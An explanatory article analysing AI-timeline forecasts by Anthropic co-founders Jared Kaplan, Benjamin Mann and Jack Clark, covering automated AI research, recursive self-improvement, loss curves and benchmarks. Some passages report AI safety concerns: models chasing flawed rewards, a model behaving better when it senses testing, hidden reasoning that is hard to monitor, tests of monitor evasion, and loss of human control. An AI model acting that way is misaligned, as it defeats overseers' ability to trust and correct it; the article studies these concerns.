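# Timeline forecasts by Anthropic's co-founders and staff other than the chief executive

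## Who the forecasters are and what they are predicting

Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models; seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

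Several of Anthropic's founders and some of its researchers have publicly said when they expect AI to take over AI research, match people in most jobs, or surpass them altogether. People in the field call such statements timeline forecasts. Forecasts from Anthropic get attention partly because the forecasters see things that outsiders do not. The company says its research institute has information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". The forecasts also meet a fair amount of suspicion. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2025 that he tends to ignore such claims from AI companies because the companies are also raising money and trying to influence policy. He made a partial exception for one Anthropic founder, whose newsletter he had long read.

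### The people

Anthropic's seven founders still run the company. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives their current roles, taken from the October 2026 share filing. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Tom Brown is chief compute officer and Sam McCandlish is chief architect. Chris Olah leads research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network. Jared Kaplan, a physicist by training, is chief science officer, though the press often calls him chief scientist.

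Jack Clark, the seventh, was a technology journalist and then policy director at OpenAI. He still writes *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter with more than 100,000 readers, according to the International Telecommunication Union's profile *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. He ran Anthropic's policy work for its first five years. In March 2026 he became head of public benefit and took charge of the new Anthropic Institute, which studies how AI affects jobs, security and society and has begun work on forecasting AI progress.

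Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic since the beginning and signs public statements as a co-founder, but the company does not count him as one in the filing. He also does not belong to the founders' joint entity, which controls just over half of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The distinction hardly matters when weighing his forecasts, because he has watched the company's models for as long as the other seven have.

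Two people have taken on leading policy roles at Anthropic since Clark moved on. Sarah Heck took over the public policy team in March 2026. In August, Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer, responsible for policy worldwide. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to a spokesperson cited in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). In his first statement, Cuéllar spoke of a "critical inflection point" but gave no date. Neither he nor Heck appears to have publicly given a year for any of the events. The closest statement is on the policy team's web page, where Anthropic says it expects to have powerful AI "in the next few years".

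The remaining forecasters are research and technical staff. Some are well known to people who follow AI, such as Julian Schrittwieser, Jan Leike and Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger. Others have only answered staff polls, and outsiders can't tell who holds which view.

### The events, roughly from easiest to hardest

The first predicted event, AI writing most code, has already happened at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an Anthropic essay that Fortune (2026) credits to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that as of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But one AI company's code is a tiny part of the world's code, and writing most of the lines is not the same as doing most of the work. Engineers still supplied the goals, and Favaro and Clark think the eightfold rise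 in lines per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The next milestone is AI doing most office work, meaning work done at a computer. Mann has proposed a test for something close to this, which he calls the economic Turing test. AI passes when an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) can be mistaken for a human contractor in half of all jobs, weighted by pay. A job that pays $200,000 counts as much as four that pay $50,000, so AI could pass while most workers still held jobs it could not do. The test measures ability, and firms take time to reorganise, so AI could also pass in a year when employers had replaced hardly anyone.

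People who argue for a date on these events, or on the harder ones, often rely on a measurement called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours, its time horizon is two hours. For software tasks, Favaro and Clark put the time horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The last increase was eightfold, which means the time horizon doubled every four months. Another year at that rate would give 96 hours, or twelve working days, which is roughly how one gets to the essay's suggestion that AI could handle tasks lasting weeks in 2027.

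A long time horizon is weaker evidence about jobs than it looks. It measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, and few employers would keep a contractor who failed half their assignments. The tasks also need a way to score the result, which a good deal of office work lacks. METR, which runs the measurement, put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and reported that this was near the top of what it could measure without writing new tasks.

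Automated AI R&D is AI research and development done entirely by AI, with no human involved. Clark described it to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* as a person telling the system "Make a better version of yourself" and the system doing so on its own. Most of the difficulty lies in removing people from the process entirely. Favaro and Clark compare Claude's progress to an employee's career, in which a junior engineer carries out a task that someone else has specified, a more experienced one receives a goal and works out the method, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. By mid-2026 Claude could do the first kind of work and much of the second, but people still did most of the third.

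In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other, and they did much better than two human researchers had. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the experiment falls short of automated AI R&D as defined here. The middle one of the essay's three scenarios also falls short, because people still set directions and judge results, even though AI does nearly all of the work and companies speed up enormously. Expecting that scenario by 2027 is very different from expecting full automation by 2027, but newspaper headlines tend to treat them as the same claim.

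Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs and trains a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. Automated AI R&D is one round of this process. Some people use the term more loosely. Favaro and Clark use it for a system that can develop its own successor autonomously, which requires only one round. Axios applied it to AI "contributing to" faster AI research, which is weaker and began some time ago. An employee who says that recursive self-improvement is close or under way could therefore mean any of these three things.

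The process also doesn't have to be fast. Clark described to Axios an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems suddenly start improving extremely quickly. Whether self-improvement leads there depends on how long each generation takes. If the first AI-designed generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months. That never exceeds 24, so in theory any number of generations fits into two years. If the supply of chips instead keeps every generation at twelve months, two years bring only two generations. Real progress would presumably fall somewhere between these cases, so a person can be confident that AI systems will start designing their successors in 2028 and still have no firm view of what the world will look like in 2030.

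Superintelligence, the hardest of the five, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Powerful AI, which is less demanding, is chief executive Dario Amodei's term for AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and can work on its own for long periods. His forecast, the reference point for everyone else's, was powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, but in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called it likely if current trends held for "only a year or two longer".

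The order is only rough. Automated AI R&D might well arrive before AI can do most office work, because AI research happens on computers, machines can often check its results, and it is the work that AI companies most want to speed up. Powerful AI is also hard to place in the order. A system that beats top experts in most fields can probably do AI research, but a system that excels at AI research might still be bad at other work, such as law.

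### Why the dates cannot be averaged

Take two forecasts, 2027 for AI doing most office work and 2035 for superintelligence. The average is 2031, which is nobody's forecast of anything.

The mistake does more damage when the events are close relatives. Recursive self-improvement cannot happen unless automated AI R&D happens at least once. Anyone who thinks consistently must therefore give it the same probability by any given date, or a lower one:

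P(recursive self-improvement by year *t*) ≤ P(automated AI R&D by year *t*)

Suppose one employee predicts automated AI R&D in 2028 and another predicts recursive self-improvement in 2031. They may hold the same view, if both expect automated R&D to take three years to lead to recursive self-improvement. Averaging their dates would give 2029 or 2030 and make the spread between them look like disagreement.

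Dates for a single event can also mislead if they stand for different degrees of confidence. The most useful single figure is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median is 2030 thinks there is an even chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2030, and may think it quite possible that it will not have happened by the end of 2045, so a median should not be read as a prediction that the event will happen that year. Other forecasters give the date by which something could happen, which might mean a 10% chance, or a date by which they would be surprised if it had not, which might mean 90%. Converting one kind of date into another requires the forecaster's other probabilities, which hardly anyone publishes. Clark gives a chance of at least 60% that there will be an AI that trains its own successor by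 the end of 2028. His median is therefore earlier than that, but how much earlier can't be worked out from that figure alone.

### Four parts of a forecast

To use a forecast, a reader needs to know the event, the date, the probability, and how the person stated it. Many public statements don't name an event that anyone could check. When Anthropic launched its institute in March 2026, it predicted that "far more dramatic progress" would follow within two years. That prediction gives a date, but no probability and no event that anyone could check in March 2028.

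An invented example shows why a forecast's event and probability matter as well as its date. Ines and Paul work at the same company, and both answer "2028" when a journalist asks about AI. Ines is giving her median for automated AI R&D, the year by which she thinks it is 50% likely. Paul means he is 90% sure that AI will write most of the code at ordinary firms by 2028, and he would put the chance of automated AI R&D by then at 5%. The journalist reports that two insiders agree on 2028, but Ines thinks automated AI R&D by that year is ten times as likely as Paul does.

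Mara and Deniz are the opposite case. Both give automated AI R&D a 20% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2036. But their answers in print are nine years apart, because a podcast host asks Mara how soon it could happen and she says 2027, while a colleague asks Deniz when he would count on it and he says 2036.

How a forecast was stated affects how much weight it deserves. An interview remark is usually short and shaped by the interviewer's question, and it is often unclear whom the speaker is speaking for. Clark told *Politico* in March 2025, in a passage Willison quoted, "We have this notion that in late 2026, or early 2027" powerful AI would exist. He could have meant himself or Anthropic, whose policy work he then ran. A written argument is better evidence because it gives reasons that readers can test and the author has had time to add qualifications.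 A poll answer can be more candid, particularly if anonymous, but it depends heavily on the wording of the question and on who replied.

Signatures give the least information about dates. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. Kaplan, Clark, Olah, Mann, Schrittwieser, Leike and Krieger all signed, as did Amodei. Its only statement about timing is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", with no year or probability. Someone who expected automated AI R&D within months could sincerely sign it, as could someone who gave it a one-in-ten chance by 2035 and thought that was enough to start preparing.

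## Forecasts given in interviews by Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann

Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann have given most of their dates in interviews. Kaplan's best-known forecast comes from a Guardian interview, *Ultimate risk: AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control*, published on 2 December 2025. He said humanity would have to decide, possibly between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He called this "the biggest decision" and said it might set off a beneficial intelligence explosion or be the moment when people lose control.

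### A date for a decision

Kaplan told the Guardian that at some point between 2027 and 2030 people would have to decide whether to let AI train its own successor. He did not say that AI would be able to do this by 2027, or that it would be doing it by 2030. The decision and the capability could easily come in different years. A government could ban the practice before any system was capable of it, or a system could become capable in 2028 and its owners could keep people in the process until 2032 because they were nervous.

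The choice arises only once an AI system can carry out every step of building its successor: picking the research questions, running the experiments, writing the training code, keeping a long training run going through failures, and judging whether the new model is better. If the system cannot do one of these steps, a person has to do it. In June 2026 Anthropic said "We are not there yet" and added that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable.

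No company would risk removing people unless doing so also brought a real advantage. Suppose AI needs eight days for a round of research and human reviewers need two days to check it. Skipping the review cuts the round from ten days to eight, which is hardly worth losing control over. If AI gets faster and needs only half a day, skipping the review cuts the round from two and a half days to half a day, which makes the company five times as fast. The temptation to skip the review therefore grows as AI improves, even if the reviewers take no longer than before.

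People must also be unsure what the system would do if left alone. If researchers could confirm that a model shared their aims and would pass them on to its successors, letting it work unsupervised would be an ordinary business decision. In the interview, as reported by Futurism's *Risky Business*, Kaplan worried that "once no one's involved in the process, you don't really know". He asked whether people would lose control of the AIs, and whether they would even know what the AIs were doing.

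Kaplan's range implies that he thinks AI could be capable of doing all of AI research before 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. He did not tell the Guardian how likely he thinks this is. Jack Clark has put the probability of an AI training its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Kaplan's range is consistent with that estimate, but it would be nearly as consistent with a probability half as high.

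There may never be a single identifiable decision. A company could stop reading its AI's code line by line, a few months later stop checking each experiment, and then let the AI choose which experiments to run. Each step would look like a sensible way to save time. Kaplan urged governments and society to take part in the decision, but if it is made in such small steps, research managers will make most of them as part of their routine work.

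### Office work and theoretical physics

In the same interview, Kaplan said that AI would be able to do "most white-collar work" in two to three years, or between December 2027 and December 2028. He was forecasting what AI could do at any job level, whether or not employers used it. Futurism took this as agreement with Dario Amodei, but Amodei had warned about job losses among junior workers, saying that AI could take over half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

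It is also unclear whether "most" refers to tasks or to whole jobs. An AI that could do 60% of the tasks in every office job and none of the rest could do most white-collar work, counted by tasks, but it would fail Mann's economic Turing test completely because it could not pass as a human contractor in any job. If Kaplan instead meant most jobs from start to finish, his forecast is close to predicting that AI will pass the test by the end of 2028.

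Kaplan has been forecasting the automation of his old field, theoretical physics, for longer. In the abstract of *Human Level AI by 2030?*, a June 2024 talk at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, Kaplan (2024) called it plausible that AI systems would be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade.

A year later, on 16 June 2025, Kaplan gave a talk called *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* at AI Startup School, an event held in San Francisco by the start-up investor Y Combinator. He is known for his work on scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the data and computing power used to train it. In the talk, he connected scaling to the growing length of the tasks that models can finish.

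Predicting the date of human-level AI from task length requires choosing how long a task a model must be able to complete to count as human-level, and the trend doesn't determine that length. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months from the 12 hours of March 2026, a model would complete half of all month-long tasks (160 working hours) by the middle of 2027, and half of all year-long tasks (2,000 hours) by about September 2028.

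Around the start of 2026, Kaplan spoke to Natalie Wolchover of *Quanta Magazine* for an article on the state of particle physics. He said that within about three years AI could be writing papers as good as those of Edward Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed, two of the most admired living theorists, and would replace theoretical physicists. Arkani-Hamed supervised Kaplan's doctorate.

In *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), the physics blogger 4gravitons wondered whether Kaplan really believed his forecast or was "just hyping up his company", but left the question open and accepted the technology for the sake of argument. Even if AI wrote papers that physicists enjoyed and trusted as much as Witten's, the blogger argued, that alone would not lead universities to replace theorists. Witten himself is retired, so he could not be fired. Universities budget separately for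 hiring and equipment, and they like to hire people who win grants, which an AI cannot apply for. The blogger thought physicists might hand most of their work to AI themselves, but one subfield at a time, with bans and scandals along the way.

The objection is a good one, but it applies only to the half of the forecast about replacement. The other half, about the quality of the papers, is the one that bears on Kaplan's view of AI. If anything, theoretical physics is a favourable case for him, because much of it needs no laboratory. In the comments under the post, a reader had already brought up a new paper in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured and then proved a formula about the scattering of gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. One formula is far less than Witten's output. Another reader pointed out that nobody was discussing Kaplan's other prediction, that AI would be building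 the particle colliders in ten years.

Kaplan's remarks about physics can also be compared over time. In June 2024 he was looking five and a half years ahead, to the end of the decade, and in early 2026 about three years ahead, to early 2029. His date stayed roughly the same or became slightly earlier, whereas a common complaint about technology forecasts is that the event always stays the same distance away. The comparison is loose, since "plausible" in 2024 was a weaker claim.

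### Kaplan's article of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, a year after the Guardian interview, Kaplan returned to AI self-improvement in an article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment (getting AI to want what its makers intend), "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Most of the article is about how companies could tell that they were getting close to recursive self-improvement.

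He was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested in November that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that no company cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. The model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. The loss is its average surprise at the word that actually comes next:

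loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *p*(correct next word)

Here *N* is the number of words and *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A correct word given a probability of 1/2 adds one bit of surprise, and one given 1/8 adds three bits. An average loss of three bits is equivalent to the uncertainty of a random choice among eight words, which is called a perplexity of eight. Lower loss means better prediction. But each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their heights.

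Companies usually keep their loss figures secret, but Kaplan published Anthropic's. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists them. Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The drop over the last seven months was almost as large as the drop over the previous fourteen. Part of that apparent acceleration comes from comparing an unreleased model with released ones, since Anthropic's best released model in November, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237.

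Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a speed limit. The main problem is that it doesn't account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which is more capable.

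His second objection is that companies could cheat with almost no downside. For example, they could change how training winds down to make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss. Making a model look bad on a capability index is harder, because the company has to sell a worse model or lie.

The third objection is about safety. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a flaw in how one of them gives out rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He offers some evidence from four Claude models that went through the same later training. In automated audits, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is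 better. He concedes this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so its score may partly reflect better behaviour during tests than outside them.

Kaplan acknowledges a good reply from Pachocki's side, that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. He answers that the AI monitors will improve along with the models they watch. The article doesn't settle whether the monitors will improve enough to offset the models' growing ability to reason without writing it down.

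He would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can get past the systems that monitor it, and a running measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people are still involved. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

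#### How near does he think the decision is?

Kaplan puts no date on recursive self-improvement in the article, but his proposals give some indication of his expectations. The third measure would gauge how far people are dropping out of the process, a change he described to the Guardian, and there would be little point in building it now if he expected that change in 2040. The pauses under discussion are also so short that they matter only when models follow each other within months. Amodei had announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Kaplan takes up Amodei's idea that a company should wait a number of days before using a new model for capability research.

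Other evidence from the company suggests the same. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes a statement in Anthropic's share filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Research at double the speed is still far from research without people, but it makes the share of time that people take up more noticeable.

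Kaplan also argues that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains. AI that did AI research could find better algorithms, and so improve its successors for a while without waiting for new data centres. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource, because experiments and reinforcement learning use a lot of it.

All of this fits the early part of the 2027–2030 range better than the late part, but it isn't proof, because someone who gave self-improvement a one-in-ten chance by 2030 might also want ways to measure it in place first.

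The wording of Kaplan's central sentence caused a small argument in the comments on Lifland (2026), *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, the day it came out. One reader complained that recursive self-improvement by definition has no human oversight, so the last three words were redundant. Another answered that there is no agreed definition, and that on some definitions the process has already started. The three words do matter, because people could do none of the research and still inspect each new model before it began work on the next one, and Kaplan's sentence does not rule that out. If he would accept that arrangement, the choice he described in 2025 has a middle option, which companies could reach well before anyone proposed removing people altogether.

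### Mann's median of 2028

Mann's forecast is the most quoted of any by an Anthropic founder other than Amodei, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. He was a guest on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025. *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), a transcript on the website of the AI commentator Alan D. Thompson, opens with the episode's trailer of highlights. In the trailer, Mann puts the 50th percentile chance "of hitting some kind of super intelligence" at "like 2028", which would make 2028 his own median forecast.

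The full answer, about 45 minutes later, differs from the trailer. Asked when superintelligence would take off, Mann said "I mostly defer to the superforecasters here", meaning people with a good record of predicting events. He named an outside forecast as probably the best available and said "their forecast is now like 2028". He then gave a vaguer estimate of his own, that a 50th percentile chance "in just a small handful of years is probably reasonable". The trailer seems to have joined the beginning of one sentence to the end of another.

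Mann almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, although the transcript, which was produced by speech recognition, has him naming Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. He jokes that the forecasters had already bought their domain name and did not want to change it, though their date had moved to 2028. That fits *AI 2027*, whose address is ai-2027.com, better than Metaculus, which has no year in its name. Later in the interview he mentions "the Metaculus story", in which an AI tries to improve itself and develops secret goals, which also fits *AI 2027*. Another set of notes on the episode, *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI* (2025), gives *AI 2027* as his source. When he discussed the same question a month earlier on No Priors' *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025), the episode's notes linked to ai-2027.com.

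#### Why it does not count as a second forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive and change the world, with two alternative endings. It draws on trends, war games and comments from experts. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI.

Mann's forecast of 2028 draws on *AI 2027*, so if the scenario gets a trend wrong, his date is wrong for the same reason. Listing both as sources for a date near 2028 counts one forecast twice. The citations can also become circular. The introduction to *AI 2027* cites the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all expected artificial general intelligence within five years. Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, then cites the scenario, and a journalist may cite Mann as confirmation of what Anthropic's chief executive said.

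Mann's endorsement is still weak evidence that nothing he had seen by mid-2025 contradicted the scenario. He had seen Anthropic's unreleased models and knew its plans, and he called the forecast probably "much more accurate" than people gave it credit for. He would presumably have been less comfortable saying so if the company's internal results had looked badly out of line with 2028. But his endorsement is much weaker evidence than a separate estimate based on his inside information would be.

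When Mann said that the forecast he had borrowed was "now like 2028", he may have meant its most likely year or its median, the year by which the event is at least 50% likely to have happened. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The two dates can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

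The authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, later revised its timelines, in November 2026, after a new METR report on AI research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects this revision and several others. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo now thinks it more than 50% likely that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. If Mann still defers to the authors, his date should have moved too, but he doesn't appear to have given a new one. He signed the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, which contains no year.

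#### What Mann meant by superintelligence

The host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked Mann to define superintelligence, and Mann returned to the economic Turing test, which he said he had not invented. In his version, an agent works on contract for one to three months, and the company decides to hire it before learning that it is a machine. He had used the test earlier in the conversation to define "transformative AI", his preferred term for AI that changes the economy, and had said the exact threshold did not matter much.

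This is a considerably lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, since AI would only have to do half of all jobs, weighted by pay, as well as an acceptable contractor. Mann's "some kind of" superintelligence may therefore be closer to Kaplan's forecast about white-collar work than to the superintelligence that Kokotajlo expects. If so, the two founders were saying similar things in 2025, and part of Mann's reputation for boldness comes from his use of the word "superintelligence".

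Mann offered a second sign, world economic growth above 10% a year, compared with about 3% at the time, but gave no date for it. Growth of 10% would double the economy in a little over seven years, instead of about 23. Mann expected society to absorb AI slowly, so AI could pass the test for half of all jobs years before growth reached 10%.

Mann did not clearly give a date for the test either. The date usually given, "likely coming by 2027-2028", comes from the summary on the episode's page, Lenny's Podcast's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*. In the transcript, Rachitsky says "2027, 2028" in a question, and Mann answers without repeating or correcting it. The summary also attributes to Mann the belief that 20% unemployment is inevitable. In the conversation, Rachitsky raises that figure as something Amodei had said, and Mann discusses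 the kinds of unemployment to expect without adopting the number. The 2027–2028 date is best read as Rachitsky's understanding of Mann's view.

Mann's reasons for expecting superintelligence soon were that scaling laws had held over some fifteen orders of magnitude, that there were still easy improvements to make in training, and that companies around the world were building data centres. These are real considerations, and his position made some of them easy to see. But he was careless in reasoning from falling prices. He said the cost of a given amount of intelligence had fallen tenfold, and that if this went on, models in three years would be a thousand times smarter for the same price. Three tenfold falls in price would make today's model a thousand times cheaper, but they wouldn't make any model a thousand times smarter.

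### How much an interview remark can bear

Interviews are fairly good at showing whether someone means what they say. Mann told Rachitsky that in a normal era he might have been lining up his three-year-old for a top school, but that he no longer thought any of it would matter. Parents don't usually base decisions about their children's education on claims they make only for marketing. At CERN in 2024, Kaplan made his forecast about physics to physicists, who were more likely to argue with it than to invest. These examples make insincerity an unlikely explanation, though they don't rule out wishful thinking or the effect of working among people who all believe the same thing.

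Their remarks also show roughly how soon both men expect major events. Kaplan's remark about colliders points to about 2036, but the other dates he and Mann have mentioned fall between 2027 and 2030. Someone whose real median was 2050 would not talk like this for two years to physicists, podcasters and newspapers. The wording is loose, but even if those dates were off by two or three years, both men would still be expecting these events within years rather than decades.

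The remarks do not support a more precise reading. Someone could naturally give Kaplan's range of 2027 to 2030 if they thought the decision had a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and an 85% chance by the end of 2030. The range would be just as natural from someone who put those chances at 3% and 40% and saw a fair chance that the decision would not arrive before 2045. A government should prepare quite differently in the two cases, because the first forecast implies that it has about four years at most, while the second implies that 2030 will most likely pass without the decision arising. An interviewer could distinguish the two by asking how likely it is that nothing of the kind happens by 2030, but neither the Guardian's report nor the podcast records anyone asking this.

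Neither Mann nor Kaplan has given reasons that connect his forecast to a particular year. Mann's list of trends explains why he expects rapid progress, but it would support 2026 or 2033 about as well as 2028, and he got the year from somebody else. Kaplan's loss figures are exact enough for anyone to check, but he has not said what level of loss, or what score on any other measure, would mean that AI no longer needed human researchers, so readers who disagree with his dates cannot tell which step in his reasoning they dispute.

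## Jack Clark's written forecast of automated AI research by the end of 2028

Unlike Kaplan and Mann, Jack Clark has published probabilities for a particular event and explained at length where they come from. He devoted all of *Import AI 455*, the 4 May 2026 issue of his newsletter, to the automation of AI research. In it, he put the chance of AI R&D with no human involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He called this a reluctant view, partly because he wasn't sure society was ready for it.

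### What the 60% means

Clark did not expect the event in 2026, and he wrote that if pushed for a 2027 probability, he would say 30%. He presumably meant by the end of 2027 rather than during 2027 alone, but the distinction makes almost no difference because he gave 2026 very little chance.

Imagine a hundred possible futures that fit these figures. In 30 of them the event happens by the end of 2027, in another 30 it happens during 2028, and in 40 it happens later or never. If 2027 passes without it, 70 futures remain, and the event happens in 2028 in 30 of those:

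P(in 2028, if not by the end of 2027) = (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%

So if the event hasn't happened by New Year's Day 2028, someone who had held Clark's view all along and learned nothing else should think it less likely than not to happen that year. If the 30 percentage points for 2028 are spread evenly over the year, Clark's median would be around the end of August.

Clark gives a 40% chance that AI research will not be automated by the end of 2028. If it isn't, he thinks that will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", and that people will have to invent something new. The current paradigm is, roughly, to train large neural networks on ever more data with ever more computing power. Most people who gave an event a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028 would expect a good share of the remaining chance to fall in 2029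 and 2030. Clark seems to expect either success within three years or a wait of unknown length, so his 60% is close to an estimate of the chance that present methods are good enough.

He probably goes too far here, because his forecast could fail even if nothing were wrong with the technology. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, or governments could restrict the research. AI companies could also slow down on purpose, which Clark himself has asked for. Clark's forecast doesn't rule out such a slowdown as a condition, but the forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, does. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives its forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

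His essay gives companies a reason to hold back. Suppose a method for aligning AI works 99.9% as well in each generation as in the one before. After 50 generations it would work about 95% as well as it did at first, and after 500 about 61% as well. A company that took this arithmetic seriously would keep people checking the results long after the AI could work without them.

Clark's forecast also leaves some doubt about what would count as success. At the start of the essay he describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and near the end he describes a frontier model able to train a successor version of itself. The first description could be true even if no company ever tried it. Neither requires the successor to be better, although he told Axios that same week that the system would make a better version of itself. A model in 2028 that repeated the recipe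 that produced it, without help, and ended up with an equally good model would meet the essay's forecast but not the one he gave Axios.

Clark expected an easier version sooner. He thought that within a year or two a model might train its successor from start to finish as a proof of concept, though with models well short of the best. The best models cost far more and need "a lot of humans working extremely hard".

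### The benchmarks

Clark drew mainly on public research papers and the products AI companies had released. Most of his evidence came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. He admitted that each benchmark has flaws and asked readers to look at the trend across all of them.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems that people reported in software projects | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
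| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Run the code behind a research paper and answer questions about the results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle, offline | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small language models through further training | none given | 25–28% (April 2026), against 51% for humans |
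| Anthropic's training-speed task | Make the program that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |

Scores on SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, are close to their ceiling. Clark points out that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a set of test images, are wrong or ambiguous, so 94% may be about as high as a benchmark score can go. He adds that most people he meets at the leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI.

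CORE-Bench, which one of its creators declared solved, covers a routine part of research. The AI receives a paper's code, installs whatever the code needs, runs it and searches the output. This work is useful and takes up a lot of researchers' time, but somebody else has already had the idea and done the experiment.

PostTrainBench is the best evidence in the essay, because it comes closest to the job of producing a successor and the AI is still clearly behind. An agent receives one small language model and trains it to score as high as possible on one test. The human score comes from the versions of the same models that their makers trained and released. The AI scores 25–28% and the humans score 51%, so Clark says the AI achieves about half of the human improvement. That is a little generous, because it assumes the models would score zero before the extra training. If they would score 8%,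 the AI adds 17 to 20 points and the humans add 43, so the AI achieves 40–47% of the human improvement. The comparison also favours the AI because the agent could train for a single test, while the makers needed a model that was good at many things.

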